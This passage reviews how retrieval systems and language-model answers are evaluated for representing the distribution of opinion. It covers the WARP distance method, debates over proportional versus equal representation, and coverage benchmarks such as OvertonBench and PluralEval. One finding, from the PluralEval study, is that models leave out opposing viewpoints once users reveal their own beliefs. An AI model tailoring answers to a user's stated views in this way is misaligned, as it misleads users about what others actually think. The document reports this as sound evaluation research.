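Compared with top-k, the W1 Minimizer reduced the distance by 80% on the hotel reviews and 69% on the car reviews. On both sets, it also beat the two methods that only spread documents apart. A further search for on-topic hotel reviews that the first search had ranked too low reduced the distance to 1.52.

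The forum result is much less clear. The W1 Minimizer reduced the distance by only 14% there, and the paper's headline reduction of at least 43% uses the W1-MMR result for the forums. But in the paper's paired analysis of 24 forum questions, the W1 Minimizer reduced the distance by 59% and W1-MMR by only 20%. According to the paper, the two analyses weight questions differently. Since the choice of weights reverses the ranking, the forum data can't show which method is better.

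A set of documents can also have a low distance without being useful, so the distance has to be reported with the match rate. On the hotel reviews, W1-MMR reached a distance of 4.02, although only about four of its 20 reviews discussed the topic. The other 16 may have had the right mix of sentiment, but a reader can't learn from them what guests think of the breakfast.

Two of the six questions on each topic are about one side only, such as "What are the biggest complaints about breakfast?", but the target is still the opinions of everyone who mentioned breakfast. A search that returned only complaints would do what the user asked, yet its results would be far from the target, so some of the apparent error in top-k retrieval may be correct behaviour.

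### How much comes from W1 itself?

WARP filters documents by topic as well as matching sentiment, so the researchers measured the two effects separately on the hotel reviews. Filtering alone lowered W1 from 13.60 to 7.38, the 45.7% reduction mentioned earlier. Choosing among the on-topic reviews by W1 then lowered it by a further 62.6%, to 2.76. Filtering accounts for more than half of the total reduction, but matching sentiment still has a large effect when every method has on-topic documents. Adding random noise to the relevance scores reduced the distance by less than 5%, so shuffling the results alone doesn't explain the gain.

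The choice of W1 over Jensen-Shannon divergence mattered far less. The two Minimizers differ only in the measure they reduce, and they found equal shares of on-topic documents. The W1 version ended 8% closer to the target on hotel reviews and 9% closer on car reviews. (The paper gives 8.7% and 9.7% because it divides the gaps by the smaller distance.) On the forums, the two versions' results were practically the same. The comparison also favours W1, because both versions are scored by W1 and only one of them is designed to reduce it.

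This gap is small because both measures are zero when the match is perfect, and a large pool of reviews usually allows a close match. The two measures gave opposite rankings for the hotel answers because they disagree mainly about which errors are worse. The choice between them therefore matters more when we judge an existing answer than when we select documents from a rich collection.

The same model-assigned labels define WARP's target and measure its success, so a consistent bias in them would go unnoticed. As another control, Thakur and colleagues therefore built a second target for the hotel topics from the reviewers' own star ratings. On average, it lay 2.88 from the original target. W1 obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. WARP's documents can then be at most 2.76 + 2.88 = 5.64 from the star-based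 target, and the top-k documents must be at least 13.60 - 2.88 = 10.72 from it. Even in the worst case, WARP reduces the distance by 47%. Star ratings cover the whole stay, however, so they are an imperfect check on opinions of the breakfast or the pool.

### What a distance between documents leaves out

WARP's target has a single axis, sentiment. Suppose the 40% of guests who complained all complained about noise, and a search returned the right share of complaints, but all about price. If the sentiment scores were the same, W1 would be zero. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with reviews that praise one thing and criticise another, which make up 4% to 8% of the total and are currently scored as neutral. They suggest that matching several axes at once would need a more general form of the method.

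All the retrieval distances above also measure only documents, and a model can write a one-sided answer from balanced documents. To measure the answer, a researcher could split it into statements, score each one and compare the shares with the population's. But this method can mismeasure an answer that gives proportions in words. "About six in ten guests were pleased, and the rest complained of noise" describes the guests accurately. Counting statements would give one of praise and one of complaint, a 50–50 split, and so a distance of 4, even if the researcher scored both opinions correctly. A fair measure would have to use "six in ten" as the weight for praise.

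## Which population an answer should reflect

A distance of zero means that an answer matches its reference population, but someone still has to choose that population. Our hotel example uses the opinions of all guests, whereas WARP's target comes only from people who wrote reviews. The reference opinions could come from four sources.

| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
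| Documents in the collection | Reviews or posts | People who never write |
| A representative survey | Answers from a sample of a defined population | Questions nobody asked, and usually people's reasons |
| Votes by recruited participants | Reactions to a list of statements | Views missing from the list, and people who don't take part |
| A named group, such as business travellers | The opinions of its members | Everyone else |

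Documents are the easiest to obtain. Agrawal and colleagues treat them as a sample of the population but acknowledge that the sample may be biased. Using documents also gives frequent writers extra weight. For example, the seller forums had more than 10,000 documents from about 8,000 sellers, so some sellers counted more than once.

Surveys can reach people who never post online, but Wu and Bodhwani advise checking how the researchers sampled people, worded the question and weighted the answers. Votes can help researchers find viewpoints, but people can only vote for views on the list. Researchers can report results by named group to show differences that an overall figure hides, but estimates for narrower groups are less certain because they have fewer respondents.

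### People who never write

Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, compared posted reviews with private ratings from a hotel group's satisfaction surveys, which included guests who never posted. Without prompting, guests with extreme experiences were the most likely to post, especially very dissatisfied ones. Yet the average posted rating was higher than the average private rating. An imaginary hotel with 1,000 guests shows how both can be true.

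| | Guests | Chance of writing | Reviews | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleased (5 stars) | 500 | 10% | 50 | 68% |
| Lukewarm (3 stars) | 400 | 2% | 8 | 11% |
| Very unhappy (1 star) | 100 | 15% | 15 | 21% |

Very unhappy guests are the most likely to write reviews, so they make up 10% of all guests but 21% of reviewers. The average rating is still higher among reviewers, at 4.0 stars compared with 3.8 for all guests, because most of the lukewarm guests don't write reviews.

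The hotel group also asked a random selection of survey respondents to post reviews. The request increased reviews most among guests with moderate experiences and made the distribution of posted ratings more representative, but those ratings still overstated the average by just as much. Even the private survey ratings leave out guests who didn't answer the survey.

The pattern extends beyond one hotel group. In *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most were at the positive end of the scale, with some at the negative end and few in between. They also confirmed that people with extreme experiences are more likely to write reviews.

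A system can therefore match the reviewers perfectly and still misdescribe the guests. Thakur and colleagues warn that faithful matching can make a biased sample seem more authoritative than it is. WARP accepts a target from outside the collection, so a hotel could supply its own guest survey. Thakur and colleagues also suggest using star ratings, but these come from the same people as the reviews. Without better data, a system can at least write "reviewers" instead of "guests" in its answer.

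### Testing the argument for matching proportions

The argument for matching proportions has three premises:

1. We can identify the population that the question is about.
2. The available sample represents that population.
3. A view's share of the population is the right weight to give it.

The relevant population is fairly clear when someone asks what guests think of a hotel, though reviews from before a renovation may be out of date. It is less clear when someone asks whether a city should ban cars from its main street. Residents, shopkeepers and commuters could all reasonably be counted, and they may disagree.

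Even if we choose the whole city, a model can match its overall opinion and still be very wrong about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall 50% right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Karaman's results show that the second premise can be badly wrong for reviews. It is closer to true for a good survey, but Sorensen and colleagues point out that for many open-ended questions, there may be no data on how common each answer is.

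The third premise has three hard cases. One is a false belief held by a minority. Suppose 20% of sellers wrongly believe that a fee rose last month. If someone asks whether the fee rose, the answer is no, and the 20% should have no weight. If someone asks what sellers think about fees, the answer should report the mistaken belief and correct it.

A small group can also have a large stake in the answer. Suppose 2% of a hotel's guests use wheelchairs and write reviews scoring -30 that complain the lift is always broken, while everyone else writes praise scoring +20. For a wheelchair user, the complaint may be the most important fact about the hotel, but a method that picks 20 reviews to minimise the W1 distance from the guests' views will leave it out. A set containing only praise is at a distance of 0.02 × 50 = 1. Replacing one of those reviews with a complaint raises complaints to 5% of the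 set and the distance to 0.03 × 50 = 1.5. When opinion is split between two scores, the method drops any view held by less than 2.5% of people if it picks 20 documents, or less than 10% if it picks five.

The third is a harmful view. Suppose 60% of reviews praise the hotel, 30% complain of noise and 10% abuse the staff for their nationality. Matching proportions would give the abuse a tenth of the answer. Thakur and colleagues recommend a safety filter that removes such opinions from both the target and the candidate documents. The answer would then be 67% praise and 33% noise complaints, and a reader couldn't tell that anything was missing. Agrawal and colleagues object to opaque filtering for this reason, and argue that representing views in proportion to their prevalence doesn't amplify fringe ones. But a harmful view can also be common, and a proportional answer would then give it a large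 share. A model could exclude the abuse and note the exclusion in its answer, although someone must still decide what counts as harmful.

Prevalence is therefore a good weight for describing how opinion divides, but a poor test of what deserves a mention.

### Equal space for every reasonable view

The main alternative to matching proportions is giving each reasonable view equal space. Researchers who study summaries of reviews and social media posts have long debated the two aims. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) justifies equal representation on the moral ground that undeserved inequalities should be corrected. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) supports proportional representation. By its standard, a summary split 50–50 is unfair if 70% of the source texts come from one political side and 30% from the other.

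Other papers leave the choice open. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines both aims and lets users set their own target, but its experiments use the source's proportions, on the grounds that a summary should follow its source. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), which evaluates summaries of political news, also includes both aims.

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) endorses no single aim, and describes a looser version of proportionality borrowed from American rules on hiring. Under a common guideline in those rules, no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if 20 reviews are selected from 60 with praise and 40 with complaints, choosing 13 with praise and 7 with complaints passes, because 17.5% (7 of 40) is more than four-fifths of 21.7% (13 of 60). Choosing 14 and 6 fails, because 15%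 is less than four-fifths of 23.3%.

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes another standard, under which a fair summary mentions the same proportion of each side's distinct opinions. Suppose the pleased guests make ten distinct points and the unhappy ones make two. An answer with five points of praise and one complaint covers half of each side's points, so it meets this standard. But 83% of its points are praise, which is too high a share for proportional representation (60%) or equal space (50%). On the paper's datasets, this standard and proportional representation gave very different results.

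If every view gets equal space, each view's share also depends on how we divide the views. For the residents who split 50%, 30% and 20% between broad expansion of car-free streets, expansion with exemptions, and no change, three equal shares would give "no change" a third of the answer. If we merged the two kinds of expansion, "no change" would get half, although no resident had changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani raise this general objection to equal weighting.

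People who want answers to reflect the proportions of opinion worry most about false balance. If an answer gives equal space to a view held by 10% of people and one held by 70%, readers may conclude that opinion is evenly divided. Koehler's experiment with balanced comments supports this concern.

Supporters of equal space worry that minority opinions will disappear from answers. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions about topics such as technology and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and judged how well a model's summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers trained a model on these judgements and used it to score summaries by 18 language models. The summaries consistently represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

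The trained model's scores correlated only moderately with people's judgements (about 0.48), though the best general-purpose model reached just 0.20 or so. The finding also doesn't show that the summaries got the proportions wrong, because even an exactly proportional summary gives a minority less room. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites this study and argues that models should represent minority views faithfully even when a summary moves towards the majority position.

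The choice of aim also affects which system appears better. Thakur and colleagues had their panel of language models judge the same answers under two definitions of fairness. Under the first, the panel was given the actual split of opinion and chose the answer that reflected it more accurately. Under the second, it chose the answer that covered more distinct viewpoints, even if rare ones got disproportionate space. The table shows how often answers written from five selected documents beat those written from ordinary top-k documents, with ties counted as non-wins.

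| | Accurate proportions | More viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| W1 Minimizer | 34% | 38% |
| Determinantal point process | 26% | 35% |

The W1 Minimizer's lead over the method that spreads documents apart shrank from 8 percentage points to 3 when the panel rewarded coverage.

The right aim depends on the question. Someone who asks how guests feel about a hotel needs to know how common each opinion is, while someone preparing for a debate on car-free streets needs the arguments, including unpopular ones. Wu and Bodhwani recommend stating whether a system estimates the distribution of opinion or deliberately changes it. An answer can serve both aims by including each reasonable view and how common it is. For example, a hotel summary could mention in one sentence that the few guests who use wheelchairs found the lift broken.

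### The worst-represented group

Agrawal and colleagues try to protect small groups by adding a term to the quantity that an ideal system would minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = W_2(P_{\text{pop}}, \hat{P}_R) + \alpha\, W_2(P_{\text{pop}}, P_{\text{reader}}) + \beta \max_{g} \Delta_g .$$

Here $\hat{P}_R$ is the distribution of opinion in the retrieved documents, and $P_{\text{reader}}$ is the distribution a reader infers from the answer. The positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the last two terms. $W_2$ resembles W1 but squares the distances before averaging them and then takes the square root, so it penalises long moves more heavily. The last term uses

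$$\Delta_g = W_2\big(P_{\text{pop}}(\cdot \mid g),\ \hat{P}_R(\cdot \mid g)\big),$$

which compares the opinions of group $g$ in the population with those of its members in the retrieved documents. Taking the maximum means that only the worst-represented group counts, however small it is.

Suppose 80% of the hotel's guests are families and 20% are business travellers, and that 70% of the families and 20% of the business travellers give praise, or 60% of guests overall. A search returns reviews from the two groups in the right proportions, but 60% of the reviews from each group contain praise. The overall distance is zero. If we use W1 to keep the arithmetic simple, the distance is 0.1 × 40 = 4 for families and 0.4 × 40 = 16 for business travellers. The worst-group term is therefore 16, whereas an average weighted by group size would be 6.4.

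However, if the search returns no reviews from business travellers, their distribution in the retrieved documents is undefined, so the formula can't penalise their absence without an extra rule. The term is also unreliable for small groups. Even if four reviews were drawn at random from the business travellers, their average distance from the group's opinions would be 6.6.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of author categories that appeared among the retrieved documents instead of calculating this term. They used attributes that a language model had extracted from the posts. With 20 documents, the enriched index reduced coverage of sellers' revenue bands from 78.3% to 68.1%, and of their experience levels from 81.2% to 75.6%. Among on-topic documents alone, coverage rose by a relative 9.6% and 31.6%, respectively. Some of that rise would occur simply because the enriched index returned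 more on-topic documents, and larger sets tend to include more categories.

### When one model labels both the target and the evidence

WARP uses the same model's labels to define its target and to score the documents it selects, so the same labeling mistake can affect both and leave the measured distance at zero.

Suppose the model misclassifies half of the hotel's complaints as praise. The target becomes 80% praise and 20% complaints, so WARP selects 16 reviews labelled as praise and 4 labelled as complaints. WARP breaks ties by relevance, so if the misclassified complaints rank lower, all 16 could be genuine praise. The measured distance would then be zero, while the true distance from the guests' 60–40 split would be 0.2 × 40 = 8. Selecting at random within each label would preserve the 60–40 split, because a quarter of the 16 reviews labelled as praise would really be complaints.

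Thakur and colleagues checked the labels against Yelp reviewers' star ratings. Across 13,533 reviews, the rank correlation between stars and labels was 0.881. When they converted the stars to the seven-step scale, the average difference was 7.2 points, less than one step. A high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias, because labels that were all 10 points too high would still correlate perfectly with the right ones while moving the target by 10 points.

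They therefore compared the targets with each other for ten hotel topics and found an average gap of 2.88, which gives the worst-case reduction of 47.4% described earlier. That figure comes from adding the gap to WARP's distance from its own target (2.76) and subtracting it from top-k's (13.60). This treats the gap as working entirely against WARP and in favour of top-k, so the real reduction is probably larger.

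Some cases are weaker than the average. The table shows the same calculation for single topics, using the published figures. $T$ is the target from the model's labels, and $S$ is the target from the stars.

| | Top-k to $T$ | WARP to $T$ | Gap between targets | WARP to $S$, at most | Top-k to $S$, at least | Guaranteed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | 14.79 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 2.22 | 13.43 | 83% |
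| Shuttle service | 21.95 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 10.68 | 17.05 | 37% |
| Nightly rate | 7.49 | 0.82 | 4.60 | 5.42 | 2.89 | None |
| Breakfast quality | 5.78 | 0.87 | 4.15 | 5.02 | 1.63 | None |

The bound guarantees an improvement for eight of the ten topics. For the other two, the nightly rate and breakfast quality, the gap between the targets is too large to guarantee an improvement, though WARP may still have improved the match.

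The check also removes only half of the circularity. It bases the target on star ratings, but the distances of 2.76 and 13.60 still depend on the model's labels for the retrieved reviews. Scoring those reviews by their own stars would be a more direct test, and the Yelp data would allow it.

### How many documents a target needs

A target also needs enough documents to be stable. Thakur and colleagues drew samples of 10 to 500 on-topic documents and measured how far each sample's distribution was from the full collection's. The average W1 error fell below 3.0 with 50 documents and below 2.0 with 100. For our hotel, random samples of 50 and 100 documents would have average errors of about 2.2 and 1.6. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many documents.

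An error of 3.0 is about as large as the distance remaining after WARP selected its hotel reviews. Targets based on 50 documents still preserved 74% to 98% of the improvement achieved with the full target.

For topics with less data, they blend the topic's own distribution with the average for the whole domain. With $n$ documents, the topic's own distribution gets a weight of $n/(n+50)$, which is one-sixth for ten documents and one-half for fifty. With ten documents, blending still reduced the distance by 61% compared with top-k. However, blending can make an unusual topic look typical. If guests generally like a chain's hotels but hate its new booking system, the first ten complaints will have little influence on the target.

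We have to collect many more reviews to represent small groups. If a group writes 2% of reviews, for example, we need about 2,500 to get 50 from that group. The target will still leave out people who never write reviews, however many we collect.

### What choosing divided topics does to the results

Both Amazon studies tested only topics on which opinion was divided. Thakur and colleagues applied an entropy threshold of 0.6, required the minority sentiment to make up at least 10% of opinions, and then chose the topics with the highest entropy.

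The hotel example shows how much this can inflate the reported gains. A search that returns only praise is at a distance of 16 when 40% of guests complain, but only 2 when 5% do. In the second case, even a perfect method could reduce the distance by only 2.

The filter also excludes the minorities most at risk of disappearing from answers. In our example, 2% of guests use wheelchairs, so the filter would have excluded their topic from the test.

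## Coverage of viewpoints

A search that matches proportions can bring its documents closer to the guests' overall opinion by dropping the wheelchair users' complaint about the lift. *Coverage* detects this kind of loss. It is the share of a fixed list of categories, here viewpoints, that appears at least once. Its companion, *validity*, is the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people actually hold. If $W$ is the list of viewpoints people hold and $A$ is the set of viewpoints in the answer,

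$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|A \cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|A \cap W|}{|A|}.$$

Researchers often call these recall and precision. The hotel's list has two viewpoints, praise and the complaint about noise. Answer D in the table is answer B plus a complaint about bedbugs that no guest made. Weighted coverage counts each viewpoint by the share of guests who hold it.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
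|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (praise only) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Answer B (right shares, muted praise) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer C (half rapture, half fury) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer D (B plus invented bedbugs) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Answers B and C both cover every view, although C's W1 distance from the guests is more than twice B's. Coverage doesn't measure how much space a view gets or how strongly the answer puts it, so one clause about noise is enough to count as covering that view. Answer D also covers every view, but it includes an invented complaint, which only validity detects.

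Both measures depend on the list. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can produce many different answers and still miss positions that people support, so people have to supply the list or check it.

### OvertonBench

The largest study of coverage with human raters is OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. They recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The 60 questions included 15 on political issues and 45 on personal values, such as religion and family. The study worked as follows:

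1. Each person received three questions at random and wrote a short answer to each, which gave about 60 people per question.
2. For each question, they read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented their own perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. Software grouped people who had voted alike, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. Each group counts as one viewpoint.
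5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's mean rating is at least 4.
6. A model's score is its average coverage over the 60 questions.

Grouping people by their votes avoids a fault of embeddings, which often place opposite opinions close together. It also lets participants decide which differences matter. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, but part of that gap exists because the groups were formed from the same votes.

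One political question was whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. The software found six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: that stricter laws would reduce violence (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%). Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models all scored zero on this question because no group gave their answers an average rating of 4, though those answers may still have contained viewpoints.

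The table gives the scores for all 60 questions, after a small statistical adjustment for differences between questions.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
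| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |

Most of these differences are too small to rank the models. On plain coverage, only Gemma differed significantly from the average.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare the scores with two baselines. Satisfying exactly one group per question would give a coverage of 0.169, which every model beat. Satisfying only the largest group would give a weighted coverage of 0.524, which only DeepSeek V3 beat. Models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group, so neglect of minorities can't fully explain their low scores.

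For almost a third of the viewpoints, none of the eight models gave an answer that the people who hold them found representative. Coverage is only 0.687 even when one model's answer is enough to count a viewpoint as covered.

The ranking also depends on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the questions about values, DeepSeek V3 had the highest (0.492) and o4-mini the second lowest (0.395). o4-mini ranked first in an earlier version of the study, which had 100 participants and 30 questions. Models with higher coverage on the political questions tended to seem more politically slanted to readers, so higher coverage does not imply greater neutrality.

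### Predicting the ratings

New models appear faster than researchers can recruit another thousand people, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. They gave it what each participant had written and how that person had rated other models' answers to the same question. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly lower than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

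The study reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores, but this is much weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, recalculated the scores, and repeated this for each of the eight models in turn. The other seven models always kept their human ratings, so the average correlation would still have been about 0.84 if the replaced model had landed at a random place in the ranking.

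Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores is a harder test. The published figures give a correlation of only about 0.26 between this ranking and the human one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in the human ratings. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the human scores are close together, but the automated version is a poor basis for ranking similar models.

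The same caution applies to its results for newer models. On the political questions, the predicted coverage was 0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 0.362 for o4-mini. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used an adjusted version of the benchmark, with a different Gemini model as the judge. On this version, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 across both sets of questions when explicitly prompted for several perspectives. These figures suggest that newer models still leave many people feeling unrepresented, but they can't show how much models have improved.

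### Other ways to make the list

OvertonBench needs new participants for every question. Other studies take their lists of viewpoints from documents, debates, online discussions or reviews, and what a score means depends on the source.

*DEBATEQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists viewpoints on 2,941 debatable questions. For each question, GPT-4 read three to five web pages, mostly from domains such as .edu and .gov, extracted the viewpoints and wrote a partial answer explaining each one. Three people then checked the results, and the researchers removed 767 partial answers.

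Instead of marking each viewpoint as present or absent, the score measures how easily a small language model can reproduce the partial answers after reading the full answer:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{PPL}(v_i \mid A), \qquad \text{PPL}(v \mid A) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln P(t_j \mid A, t_{<j})\Big).$$

Here $v_i$ is a partial answer, $A$ is the answer under test, and $t_1$ to $t_N$ are the words or word fragments of the partial answer. PPL stands for *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the small model has as options at each step. A lower total is better. Suppose hotel answer A gives a perplexity of 6 for the praise and 14 for the noise complaint, while answer B gives 7 and 8. B is better, with a total of 15 compared with 20 for A. But another answer with 3 and 12 would tie with B despite barely helping with the complaint, so an answer can get a good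 total even if it misses a viewpoint.

The score agreed with people's rankings of answers more closely (rank correlation 0.825) than grades from GPT-4o did (0.706). Xu and colleagues used the score to test 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were generally good at recognising that a question was debatable, but varied considerably in how many perspectives they explained. Retrieval improved the commercial models but did not help every model.

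These lists cover the viewpoints found on the chosen websites, which may not match what people think. They can also contain near-duplicates. On whether birth order affects personality, one listed viewpoint is that it has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five" traits, and another is that it has no effect on four of those five. An answer that explains this position gets credit for it twice.

Chen and Choi's benchmark, BERDS, measures how well retrieved documents, rather than written answers, cover the perspectives on a question. The questions come from surveys and debate sites, and each has a list of perspectives, 2.3 on average. GPT-4 wrote many of these perspectives, often by turning one side's statement into its opposite. On the main score, a question gets 1 if the top documents together contain every listed perspective, and 0 otherwise. If the list is longer than the number of documents,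 the documents only need to contain as many perspectives as there are documents. A second score gives the share of documents that contain at least one listed perspective.

In the best result, 67% of the top five documents contained a listed perspective, but they often repeated the same side, so only about 40% of questions had all their perspectives covered. When the same search software used Wikipedia instead of a large collection of web pages, it covered all the perspectives for only 18% of questions. All-or-nothing scoring suits a list of two perspectives, but with a list of ten, a search that found nine would score the same as one that found none.

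Lists taken from online discussions can include views that nobody would think to write down in advance. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected about 1,200 threads from three Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. Their method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and summarises each group. A language model judges which summaries an answer expresses. The method reports validity, coverage and their harmonic mean, $F_1$. Hotel answer D has a validity of 0.67 and a coverage of 1, so its $F_1$ is 0.8. Answer A has a validity of 1 and a coverage of 0.5, so its $F_1$ is 0.67.

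The main finding is that models cover fewer viewpoints when users reveal their beliefs, because they leave out opposing views. Revealing a belief also made a model less accurate at judging which opinions were popular. In a test on the forum about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time with a neutral prompt and 71.2% with a biased one.

The public reviews of the paper raise two doubts about the scores. One reviewer objected that part of the study counts viewpoints across several answers, although a user normally sees only one. The hundred one-sided hotel answers would have full coverage if counted together. Another reviewer asked how reliably the model matches answers to opinions. To check this, Mundada and colleagues had two people judge 100 pairs, and the model agreed with them 80% of the time. When it disagreed, it was usually too lenient,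 accepting opinions that were related but subtly different. If it accepted half of the pairs and nearly all 20 errors were of this kind, about two in five of its matches were wrong. The researchers argue that this leniency affects all the tested models equally, so comparisons between them still hold. That may not be true if some models write longer or vaguer answers, which offer more chances for a loose match.

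Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), another benchmark that draws on the site, warns that noisy and loosely related comments can get into the data.

### Single points and combinations

A model can cover every point that people make without covering the ways people combine them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* measures both kinds of coverage for book reviews. Software first sorts similar sentences from human reviews of a book into groups called *aspects*, such as the ending or the writing style. It then counts how often each review mentions each aspect and sorts reviews with similar counts into five groups, called *perspectives*. Coverage is the share of aspects, or of perspectives, that appear at least once in a model's reviews.

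The table shows the results when models wrote in the voices of different personas.

| | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT 4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |

Gemini mentioned almost every aspect, but its reviews fell into fewer than two of the five perspective groups on average. The rankings of the models by aspects and by perspective groups are exact opposites. This may be because a model that mentions nearly every aspect in every review produces reviews that all resemble each other. If a hundred reviews of our hotel each mentioned the noise, the price and the breakfast, they would cover all three aspects but contain only one combination of them.

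Neither measure quite captures viewpoints as defined here. Sentences about the same aspect can disagree, and the study found a group in which one sentence expressed the opposite sentiment to the rest. The perspective groups may also partly reflect review length, because a long review has higher counts than a short one even if both reviewers think the same. The software also always makes five groups, however many distinct perspectives reviewers have on a book.

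### How much people would cover

Coverage can be at most 1, but that may be an unfair standard for a limited number of answers. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) therefore measured how much of one group's responses a second group of people would cover. They compared models with people on three open-ended tasks: thinking of unusual uses for an object, naming unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

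Their framework uses an embedding model to place every response in a space and counts two responses as a match if they are within a set distance of each other, so it doesn't need a list of categories. Coverage is the share of human responses that match at least one model response. Validity, which they call the in-boundary rate, is the share of model responses that match at least one human response.

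They illustrate this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model's answers are lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its lassoing answer matches both human lassoing ideas and its swing answer matches the human one, so coverage is 3/4. None of the people suggested a lash, so validity is 2/3.

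The table gives the average for five small open models, each tested at two levels of randomness, alongside an equally large sample of people.

| | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | Validity, models | Validity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models had higher validity than people but much lower coverage. A model can get a high validity score by repeating typical responses, so high validity alone does not show quality. Sampling more randomly raised average coverage of unusual uses from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered validity from 0.97 to 0.92. The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses. In the fan fiction, they were more likely to miss passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter universe or with fragmentary prose.

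The matching distance strongly affects the result. For unusual uses, the models covered between 21% and 60% as much as people did, depending on whether Yang and colleagues used a short or a long distance. The models covered less than people at every distance they tested. For questions of opinion, the framework would also need an embedding model that separates opposing stances.

Participants in OvertonBench rated only answers written by models, so we don't know how a careful person's attempt to present all sides would have scored. A coverage of 0.4 shows that many groups felt unrepresented, but it doesn't show how much better a single answer of reasonable length could do.

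### Caricature, splitting and length

A method that only checks whether an answer mentions a complaint would count even a caricature of it, such as "a few oversensitive guests grumbled about noise". *Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses this kind of check. It starts with a fixed list of values linked to a situation, such as free speech for taking down an online forum, and uses software to judge how many of them a response reflects. OvertonBench would probably detect the caricature, because guests who couldn't sleep would give the answer a low rating.

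But a low rating can have other causes. A guest might give only a 3 to an answer that describes the noise fairly, because the description was too brief or because praise took up most of the answer. Averaging the ratings can also mislead. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered when most of its holders feel represented, but they test for this by requiring a mean rating of at least 4. If six guests rate an answer 5 and four rate it 2, most feel represented, but the mean is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missing.

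Splitting the viewpoints in a list more finely can change an answer's coverage even when the answer stays the same. If we divide the noise complaint into street noise, noisy neighbours and a loud bar, the coverage of an answer that praises the hotel and mentions only street noise falls from 1 to 0.5.

Unweighted coverage gives a group of one person as much influence as the largest group, and OvertonBench contains extreme cases of this. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.15, but its weighted coverage was 0.82. The published scores imply that 61 people answered and that the two covered groups contained 50 of them. The other 11 people therefore made up 11 groups of one. Some may have held distinct views, but others may just have voted in an unusual way.

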